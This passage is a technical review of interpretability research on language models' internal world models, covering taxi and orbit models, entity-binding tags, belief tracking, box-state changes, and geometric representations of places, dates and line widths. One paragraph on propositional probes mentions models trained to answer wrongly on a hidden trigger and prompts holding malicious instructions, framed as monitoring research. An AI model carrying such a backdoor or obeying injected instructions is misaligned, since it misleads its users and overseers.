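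A model can also pass the compression test by making the same mistakes after both routes. Early in training, one model passed 40% of the time, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the streets. The detour test is also ambiguous because no single forced turn disrupted the position signal much, but repeated turns pushed the taxi into long, unlikely rides far from its destination. Tests of outputs can show that a model is unreliable but may not identify the cause.

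An accurate map in one model also doesn't mean that the others have one. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to Vafa and colleagues' three models and to two smaller ones from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). Teoh and colleagues trained both smaller models on the same random walks, for six passes instead of one. They also trained the second to predict its own next activation vector from the current vector and the next token, which encourages a compact summary of the ride.

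| Training | Intersections read reliably | Next intersection read by probe | Long rides with no illegal turn | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model that predicts its activations | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

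Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the two shortest-path models, which track the direction to the destination but show little sign of an accurate map. The random-walk models differ mainly in how reliably they track their location. The large model's map is about as good as the small ones', but it loses track of its location roughly three to six times as often. The small models' longer training may explain part of this difference.

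### From orbits to forces

Tests with detours and distant destinations still involve predicting the next turn in Manhattan, so they don't show whether a model can apply its knowledge to a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using planets. Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses could predict where a planet would go, but Newton's laws also applied to other problems. The team trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems to see whether it would also go from predicting orbits to learning more general laws. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

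They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives its strength as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, the researchers searched for formulas that matched the model's predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and ignored distance altogether.

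A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the task was possible. The transformer could have been at a disadvantage because a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, but the researchers included two true force values from every test orbit. Only the distance varied within an orbit, so the model mainly had to learn how force changes with distance.

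The team also used a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They generated many small datasets in which the answer depended only on the state of the system, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and compared the copies' predictions on new inputs. A model that generalises from the true state should treat inputs with the same state alike and distinguish between inputs with different states. The orbit model often made similar predictions for very different states.

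Models trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the models generalise from the set of legal moves instead of the full board. The taxi model shows that a model can group states this way and still represent each one accurately. Training on Othello helped with some new tasks but not others. A transformer that had learned to predict moves could tell which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters.

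Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's vector had an *R*² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

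Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates for a simpler system with one planet. They added noise to the past positions during training, which made the models less sensitive to their own small errors. What the models encoded depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

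Newton's laws suggest why. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

To predict the next position, a model that has only the last two needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With a longer history, it can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, which also gave more accurate predictions over long periods.

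The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can encode forces if its inputs and memory favor doing so. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not edit the force representation or repeat the transfer test, so it is unclear whether their two-position model uses that representation to predict orbits or could apply it to a new task.

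## Objects, people and changing facts in ordinary text

The game and taxi models each learned a small, fixed world. An Othello board always has the same 64 squares and Manhattan always has the same intersections, so a model can use a separate direction for each one. Ordinary text introduces new people and objects in every passage and combines them freely. A model trained on it needs a way to record facts that may never have come up before, such as that the apple is in Box 1 and the peach is in Box 2, and to update them when somebody moves the apple.

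### Early evidence from beakers and a text game

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such facts in BART and T5, two models pretrained on ordinary text. They trained the models further on two kinds of passage. One kind listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other came from a text game in which a player explores rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. Using linear probes, they then read the final state of each beaker or object from the activations.

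For T5, the probes gave the exact contents of 75.5% of beakers. Assuming that nothing had changed was right for 62.7%, and probes on an untrained network were right for 64.9%. In the game, the probes were right about 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for always guessing the most common state. They recovered the whole situation much less often, in 14.3% of the beaker passages and 53.8% of the game passages.

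The beaker probes used activations at the words describing each beaker's initial state. This works because BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so a later instruction can affect the activations at earlier words. In most current language models, the activations at a word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so those at a beaker's first mention cannot reflect later changes to the beaker. These models must store or assemble the current state elsewhere.

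Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They wrote two versions of a passage, one that emptied the first beaker and one that emptied the second. They then replaced the activations for the second beaker's description in the first version with those from the second. Neither version described two empty beakers, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 wrote after this swap made sense if both were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered versions.

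The experiment didn't show whether the models' mistakes came from errors in the states that the probes read. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions instead of their activations, and the results suggested that the models either didn't capture the world state or didn't use it.

### Tags that bind one thing to another

Suppose a model added its vectors for "apple", "peach", "Box 1" and "Box 2". The sum would be the same if the two fruits swapped boxes. Keeping track of which fruit is in which box is called the binding problem.

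Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve it with tags, which they call binding IDs. The model adds one pair of matching tags to the first entity and its attribute, and another pair to the second:

activation at entity = *f*(entity) + *b*ₖ, and activation at attribute = *g*(attribute) + *c*ₖ,

where *f* and *g* depend only on the words, and *b*ₖ and *c*ₖ depend only on which pair it is. To answer a question about an entity, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches.

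They tested this on LLaMA 30B with short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Across 500 passages, they averaged the difference between the activations at the second country and at the first. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves *c*₂ − *c*₁. Adding this vector at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" exchanges the tags without changing the countries, so the model should now place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fits the text:

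| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row is the best evidence for matching tags, because two edits that each ruin the answers cancel out when combined. The tags also encode more than a word's position in the passage, since the answers hardly changed when the researchers altered the model's position signals so that the two names appeared to have swapped places.

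The tags seem fairly general. In passages about three people, tags taken from similar passages gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave 47%, compared with 33% for guessing. The tags worked more reliably in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound things together differently.

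### Looking back for the answer

When a question follows a passage, a model processes the passage without access to the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how tags let the model retrieve information from the passage later, when it is needed. In this mechanism, called a lookback, the model makes two copies of a tag. It places one copy, the address, at an earlier token beside information that may be useful later, and the other, the pointer, at a later token. Attention compares the two and, if they match, brings the information to the later token.

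They studied Llama 3 70B on stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model reaches "coffee" in four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and objects carry tags for their order. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" carries copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag, along with a tag of its own that marks it as the second drink.
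3. The question brings copies of Carla's and the cup's tags to the final token. They match the copies at "coffee", so the final token receives the tag for the second drink.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this tag to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

Patching the final token confirmed that it holds a tag for the answer before it holds the word itself. The researchers took the replacement activations from a story with different drinks, where the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they patched layers after 56, the model answered "tea". When they patched layers between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the story it was reading, so the patch at those layers must have carried something like "first drink".

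A model can tell two pairs apart by their order alone, but order works less well in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed a patch that separates three ways a model could find an answer. The model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is asked what Tim loves. The patch comes from another passage, in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves.

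| What the patch could carry | Answer it would produce |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The word in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |

When the list had 20 pairs or triples, position determined nearly all the answers at the beginning and end, but only about 20% in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that position identifies the right group only roughly there. The word in the question and the direct pointer locate the group more exactly.

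How much each mechanism contributes depends on word order, because a token can hold information only about what came before it. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store the link between Tim and tea at the token "tea", but not at "Tim". It therefore relies on the word in the question when the answer comes last in its group, and on a pointer when the answer comes first.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in one formula. The score for group *i* is

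*w*₁ × (a bell curve centred on the tagged position) + *w*₂ (if group *i* contains the word in the question) + *w*₃ (if the pointer leads to group *i*).

They fitted the weights and the width of the curve, which is widest for groups in the middle. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to those of a small Gemma model. Using exact position alone scored 0.44, and treating every group as equally likely scored 0.50. The same mixture appeared in all nine models they tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

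They then put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long documents.

### What a character in a story knows

Psychologists use a short story to test whether children can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. In the story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say she will look in the basket.

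Lookbacks suggest how a language model could pass such a test without storing a separate copy of the world for each character. In the story about drinks, the token "coffee" carries one tag for Carla, who poured it, and another for the cup. A question about Carla and the cup matches both tags, but a question about what Bob believes the cup contains matches only the cup's tag, and the model has been instructed to answer "unknown" in that case. In the story about the marble, "basket" could likewise carry Sally's tag and "box" Anne's, so that a question about Sally would lead back to the basket.

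The answer changes if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Prakash and colleagues traced this to a third lookback, which starts from a tag at the added sentence. They patched activations from a story where one character can see the other into a story where they cannot. Up to about layer 23, patching the added sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. After layer 31, patching the question did the same. Between those layers, only patching both worked, as expected of a lookback, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched. The lookback appears to fetch Carla's order tag, which would let the model use what Carla did when answering the question about Bob, though stories with two characters cannot establish this.

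These stories are easier than the one about Sally because each object is filled only once, so a character may lack information but never believes something false. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a separate collection of stories about beliefs. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which linear probes decoded different characters' beliefs and changing the representations of those beliefs altered the models' answers. The text of a story specifies what each character saw, but a model usually has to infer its user's traits from indirect signs.

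### Reading out whole facts

Researchers can read complete facts from a model's activations if tags show which words belong together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* for passages about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. They used differences of means to build one probe that detects names at each token and three others that detect countries, jobs and foods. For each country, job or food detected, the method picks the name whose tag matches best. It produces LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru) from a passage about Alice in Laos and Bob in Peru.

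To measure how well two tags match, the researchers had to find the part of the activations that holds them. They removed the difference between the two people's tags, after which the model picked between the two countries at random. They then searched for pairs of directions, one added at a name and the other at a country, that made the model answer correctly again.

The probes were trained only on simple template sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, where their accuracy was within 10% of that of the model's own answers. They were more accurate than the model's answers in three situations designed to mislead it: when the prompt contained a malicious instruction, when the model had been trained to answer wrongly in response to a hidden trigger, and when a person's job went against gender stereotypes. In these cases, the model had apparently encoded the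 facts correctly but still answered wrongly.

This is a promising way to monitor models. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that earlier probes could detect only propositions that someone had anticipated, and that building facts from separately detected words partly eases this limitation. The probes still find only names, countries, jobs and foods from lists the researchers chose in advance. Another limitation is that the passages describe situations in which nothing changes.

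### Boxes whose contents change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied passages in which things do change. Each describes seven boxes and then adds, removes or moves objects. In one example, Boxes 3 to 6 never change, and the others do:

| Text so far | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
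| PUT: the watch goes into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| REMOVE: the jar leaves Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| MOVE: the apple goes from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The passage ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model must continue with the peach, the watch and the apple. A simple program would update a table like this one after every sentence. To test whether language models do the same, the researchers trained two sets of linear probes on activations at the final token, mainly in CodeLlama 13B. One set predicted which box each object was in, if any, while the other predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the last sentence.

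For objects mentioned in the passage, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy at every layer, while the probes for the queried box reached about 0.9. Part of this gap exists because the first task is harder. A random guess is right about 12% of the time for all boxes and 50% for the queried box. The 0.9 also overstates how well the probes locate objects, because only 57% of the objects they placed in the queried box were there. The model might still encode the full table in a form these probes cannot detect, just as Othello probes for black and white missed a board encoded as "mine" and "yours".

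Tang and colleagues also probed the box number in each sentence, where a model that kept a running record might store that box's current contents. Only 13% of the objects the probes predicted were in the box. The model might instead work through the changes only after the question arrives, in order, one layer after another. The box's earlier contents should then be easiest to read in earlier layers, but they were not. The model seems to gather the relevant sentences all at once when the question arrives.

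For PUT, the model does this in much the same way as a lookback. The researchers used path patching to find attention heads that attach the watch's order tag to the number 1 in the PUT sentence. When the question mentions Box 1, other heads attend to that earlier "1" and retrieve the tag. Heads at the final token then use the tag to find "watch" and raise its score. The model retrieves the peach from the opening description in a similar way. The early steps use mostly different heads for the opening description and the PUT sentence, but they pass the tags through the same part of the activations.

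The model handles REMOVE differently, in effect marking the jar as gone from everywhere instead of just from Box 2. Adding a sentence that removed an object made that object less likely as an answer relative to the other objects in the passage, even when the question was about a different box. Probes found a "removed" signal at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing the signal at the name made the model include the object in its answer again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect.

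MOVE combines the two, marking the apple as "removed" and adding a tag that places it in Box 1. Taken literally, the "removed" mark should also suppress the apple in Box 1, so the new tag must somehow outweigh it.

In the original test, marking an object as gone everywhere gives the right answer, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 passages for each of three cases where it should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

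| Case | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The pills are a clearer test than the hat, which is slightly unfair because a person might assume that the writer had confused the boxes and meant to remove it. Erasing the "removed" mark restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures with the hat and 73% of those with the pills, but in only 24% of those with the peach, where the model must also get the order of events right. Predicting new mistakes and then fixing many of them is strong evidence for the mechanism. But the larger model handled the returning peach almost perfectly, so it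 must have some way to override the mark.

Both models are also fairly weak at the task. Without examples in the prompt, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes at most 29% of the time. With two worked examples, Llama's accuracy fell from 91% after one change to 57% after seven. Models that are better at tracking objects may do it differently.

### Combining changes across layers

Some models combine changes step by step. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to predict where each object ends up after a series of rearrangements, as in a game with shuffled cups. It found that the models used two methods, both of which work because neighbouring moves can be merged without knowing where the cups started.

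Suppose three cups start in the order ABC and go through four swaps: places 1 and 2, places 2 and 3, places 1 and 2 again, and places 1 and 3. The first two swaps combine into one move, which turns ABC into BCA by shifting every cup one place to the left, with the first cup going to the end. The last two combine into a shift one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front. These two shifts cancel, so the cups end up in the order ABC. Merging moves in pairs takes two rounds for four swaps and only ten for 1,000, because each round halves the number of moves. A transformer can carry out successive rounds in successive layers.

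In the other method, the model first uses whether the number of swaps is odd or even to rule out some of the answers. After an even number, only three of the six possible orders can occur: ABC, BCA and CAB. The model then merges moves to choose among the remaining answers.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because the box passages name each object whenever it moves. A model can locate the apple from the last sentence about it, but has to combine the swaps to work out where a cup is. The training objective may also matter. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that navigation models trained to predict several tokens ahead gave more similar activations to routes with the same future than models trained only on the next token did.

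If a larger model applied one change per layer, it would soon run out of layers, as Othello-GPT would. Merging changes in pairs lets it handle far more of them, but a long enough sequence will still need more rounds of merging than the model has layers.

Written reasoning relaxes this limit. If the model writes "Box 1 now holds the peach and the watch" before it reads the next change, that line becomes part of the text, and the model can look it up and pass the result through all its layers again. The number of steps can then grow with the length of the text. In Tang and colleagues' models, the "removed" signal at the box number also grew weaker as the list of changes got longer. They suggest that writing down the current contents would help with this too, because the model would need to rely on such signals only over short distances.

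## Places, dates, quantities and uncertainty as shapes

Tags are enough to tell separate items such as boxes or people apart, but latitudes, dates and probabilities vary by degree, and unrelated labels for 1850 and 1851 would not show that the years are adjacent. Language models tend to give nearby values similar activations, so the activations for one quantity form a shape. The shape may be a straight line, a circle if the quantity repeats (as in the taxi model's goal compass), or a curve through several dimensions. Such shapes are fairly easy to find, but showing that a model computes with them is much harder.

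### Latitude, longitude and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama 2 base models represent where places are and when things happened. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, with further sets for the United States and New York City. They also collected three sets of dates: when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when headlines appeared in a newspaper. They ran each name or headline through the models, saved the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or date from those activations.

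The probes for the largest model (70 billion parameters) reached an *R*² of 0.91 for places around the world when tested on names left out of their training. An *R*² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The score was 0.84 for years of death but only 0.36 for places in New York, many of which are obscure. Probes with an extra layer did hardly any better, so the information is available in a linear form.

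A probe like this can appear to find a map that the model doesn't have. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, the probe could learn that "in Peru" means about 9 degrees south and 75 degrees west, and put every Peruvian town there. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For places in the missing country, about 16% of all predictions landed closer to the true location than the place's own prediction did, compared with 7% when no country was left out and 50% for guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The researchers called this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

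Their causal tests were small. The researchers found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Fixing one "time neuron" in the 7-billion-parameter model at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Switching off one "space neuron" harmed predictions about climate most, and switching off another mostly affected sentences about Europe. The model evidently uses these neurons, but a neuron that represented only "tropical" or "European" could have the same effects as the space neurons.

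### Maps from word counts

One objection is that text alone yields rough maps, which researchers had shown before large language models existed. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using latent semantic analysis, which relies only on which words occur in the same passages. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that such studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

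Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, therefore repeated the comparison on the places Gurnee and Tegmark used. He used static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. These give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. He represented each place by averaging the vectors for the words in its name. He also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name.

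| Vectors | *R*² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Llama 2 clearly scores highest. But a rule that puts every place at the average location of its country reaches an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a high *R*² mostly requires getting the country right. Within a country, even Llama 2 orders places poorly. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, probes on all the vectors did worse than guessing the average location.

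The comparison somewhat favors the Wikipedia vectors, since only Llama 2 has to work out which place a name refers to. A median error of 758 km is also a real improvement over 2,448 km. Still, a good probe score is much weaker evidence of a map than it seemed in 2023.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved why word counts produce such shapes. Their theory concerns word vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur together, measured roughly by

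log( *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*)) ),

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear in the same stretch of text. Suppose this number depends only on how far apart two months are, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. The learned vectors are then made of waves. In the two largest dimensions, month *m* is at a multiple of

(cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12)),

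which draws a circle. Smaller waves with shorter periods add ripples in further dimensions. Years form an open curve instead, because they don't repeat, and places form a curved sheet. A linear probe can combine a few of these waves to recover a date or a latitude.

The predicted shapes matched both simple word vectors and the activations of large language models. The months still formed a circle when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also associated with seasons.

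Any system that has learned the statistics of text should therefore be expected to have a map in its activations. This can still be a real map, because the statistics get their shape from the world. To show that a model uses the map, researchers would need to edit it and find many specific changes in the model's output. Suppose they changed only the part of the activations that encodes Lima's location, moving the city to Norway. A model that uses the map should then change its answers about Lima's distance to Oslo and whether Lima is farther north than another city, but not about when Lima was founded. The taxi experiments included a test of this kind. When researchers edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the model's next turn was correct for that intersection. The experiments on single neurons in Llama 2 fall well short of such a test.

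### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found planes where the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and others where the months do. They argued that each circle is a single two-dimensional feature, because no choice of axes splits it into two independent features.

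A circle suits calendar arithmetic because addition becomes rotation. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and put day *n* at an angle of *n* × 360/7 degrees. Saturday is then at 257.1 degrees. Adding three days turns it by another 154.3 degrees to 411.4, which is the same direction as 51.4 degrees, the angle for Tuesday. The week wraps around without any extra step. A network can carry out the rotation by multiplying and adding coordinates:

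cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*.

Some small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic use such a method, which researchers call the "clock" algorithm.

Engels and colleagues tested larger models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly and 29 of 49 about weekdays. The researchers then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. Later layers therefore use the position on the circle to determine which day the question is about.

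Later layers can calculate a month without rotating a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25.

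The best evidence for this account comes from swapping parts of activations between prompts. When the researchers moved the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Over 60% of swaps in this direction gave the expected number or that number plus 100, and none made the model name a month. The swaps also distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, although both correspond to March.

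The model does represent the sum on circles, but these repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which suits decimal digits rather than a calendar. The same 28 neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The two studies are compatible, since Engels and colleagues edited the input circle before the addition. But at least for this model, the shape of the input was a misleading guide to how it adds.

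The positions between days on the circle of weekday activations may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle recorded continuous time. But in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees in Llama 3.1 8B, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by about a minute at most, whereas steering equally far in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to represent the days as seven separate points that happen to lie on a circle.

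### Counting characters to the end of a line

In one well-studied case, the model does compute with the curve. Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often break at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks. Its input is tokens, not characters, so it isn't given the length of a line directly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks.

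In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before it. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

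Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the character counting. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens in the line. The head multiplies that estimate by the average token length, about four characters, and adjusts for long or short tokens. Different heads cover different ranges, and the model sums their outputs. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

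The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts distinct, while a separate dimension for each count would use up too much of the residual stream. The curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones apart.

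The line break token stores the width of the line it ends on another curve. To compare the two, the model uses attention heads that rotate one curve against the other. A simplified version has both curves as circular arcs, with two degrees per character. The count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and the width of 50 is at 100. Suppose a head turns the count forward by 10 degrees, or five characters, before taking the dot product with the width. For vectors of length one, the result is

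cos(100° − 84° − 10°) = cos 6° = 0.99.

For a line width of 50, the match would be only 0.64 at a count of 20 and exactly 1 at 45, so the head attends most strongly to the line break when five characters remain. The same rotation works for a width of 80, where the match peaks at 75, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each width. This wouldn't work if the count were stored as a single number, because the product of the count and the width would keep growing as the count increased.

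The real curves behave much like the simple ones. Before the rotation, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, the best-matching pairs, in which the count is slightly below the width, reach nearly 1. The head that the researchers examined most closely gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so a precise estimate requires several heads with different offsets.

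Near the end of the network, the model stores the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. The line should break when the word is longer than the remaining space, so a flat boundary separates the cases where it should break from those where it shouldn't. A classifier based on this boundary ranked a real line break above another token 91% of the time.

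Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account by editing the model's activations. When they replaced the activations in the six-dimensional space with their average for another count, they changed whether the model broke the line. Removing that space had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

They also used the mechanism to predict mistakes. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", a marker in programmers' records of code changes, after which it can make sense to restart the count. Inserting "@@" into the example about aluminum, without changing the line's length, diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that didn't were mostly related to code. Errors in the character count thus explain the model's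 mistakes, so the count meets the last of the four conditions for representation as well as the first three.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's representation of the count with place cells in mice. They found ten sparse features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 for one and 45 to 65 for another. These ranges overlap, like the stretches of a straight track that different place cells respond to. The ranges widen as the count rises, a pattern also found in animals' sense of number. Other features resemble boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall.

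The similarity depends partly on the method. A place cell is a physical cell, whereas the ten features are directions found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which has to approximate any smooth curve with a few overlapping pieces. The researchers treat the features and the continuous curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and they say the biological analogies are imperfect. The comparison covers only what the cells and features respond to, so it doesn't show that mice and language models compute position in the same way.

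### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A model's uncertainty can have a shape too. Suppose a source of text switches at random between two hidden states, A and B, and a reader sees only the symbols it produces. At first the reader gives each state a probability of 0.5. A symbol then appears that has a probability of 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source was in A is now

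(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 = 0.727.

The source may switch before the next symbol. If it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, the probability of A for the next step is

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.

If the same symbol appears again, the reader starts from 0.682 and the probability of A rises to 0.851. If a different symbol appears, it falls to 0.380. For any number of states, the rule is

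new belief = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾),

where η is the list of current probabilities and each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of producing symbol *x* while moving from one particular state to another.

With two states, one probability determines the belief, so every possible belief is a point on a line. With three states, the probabilities must add up to one, so the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. Each sequence of symbols leads to a point in the triangle, and together these points form a pattern that depends on the source.

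Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this pattern inside a small transformer. They trained it on symbols from a three-state source whose beliefs form a fractal, with fine detail at every scale. For each sequence, they calculated the correct belief *b* and recorded the activation *a*, a vector with 64 entries. They then used linear regression to find the *W* and *c* that make

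*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

as accurate as possible, and plotted the predicted beliefs. The fractal appeared.

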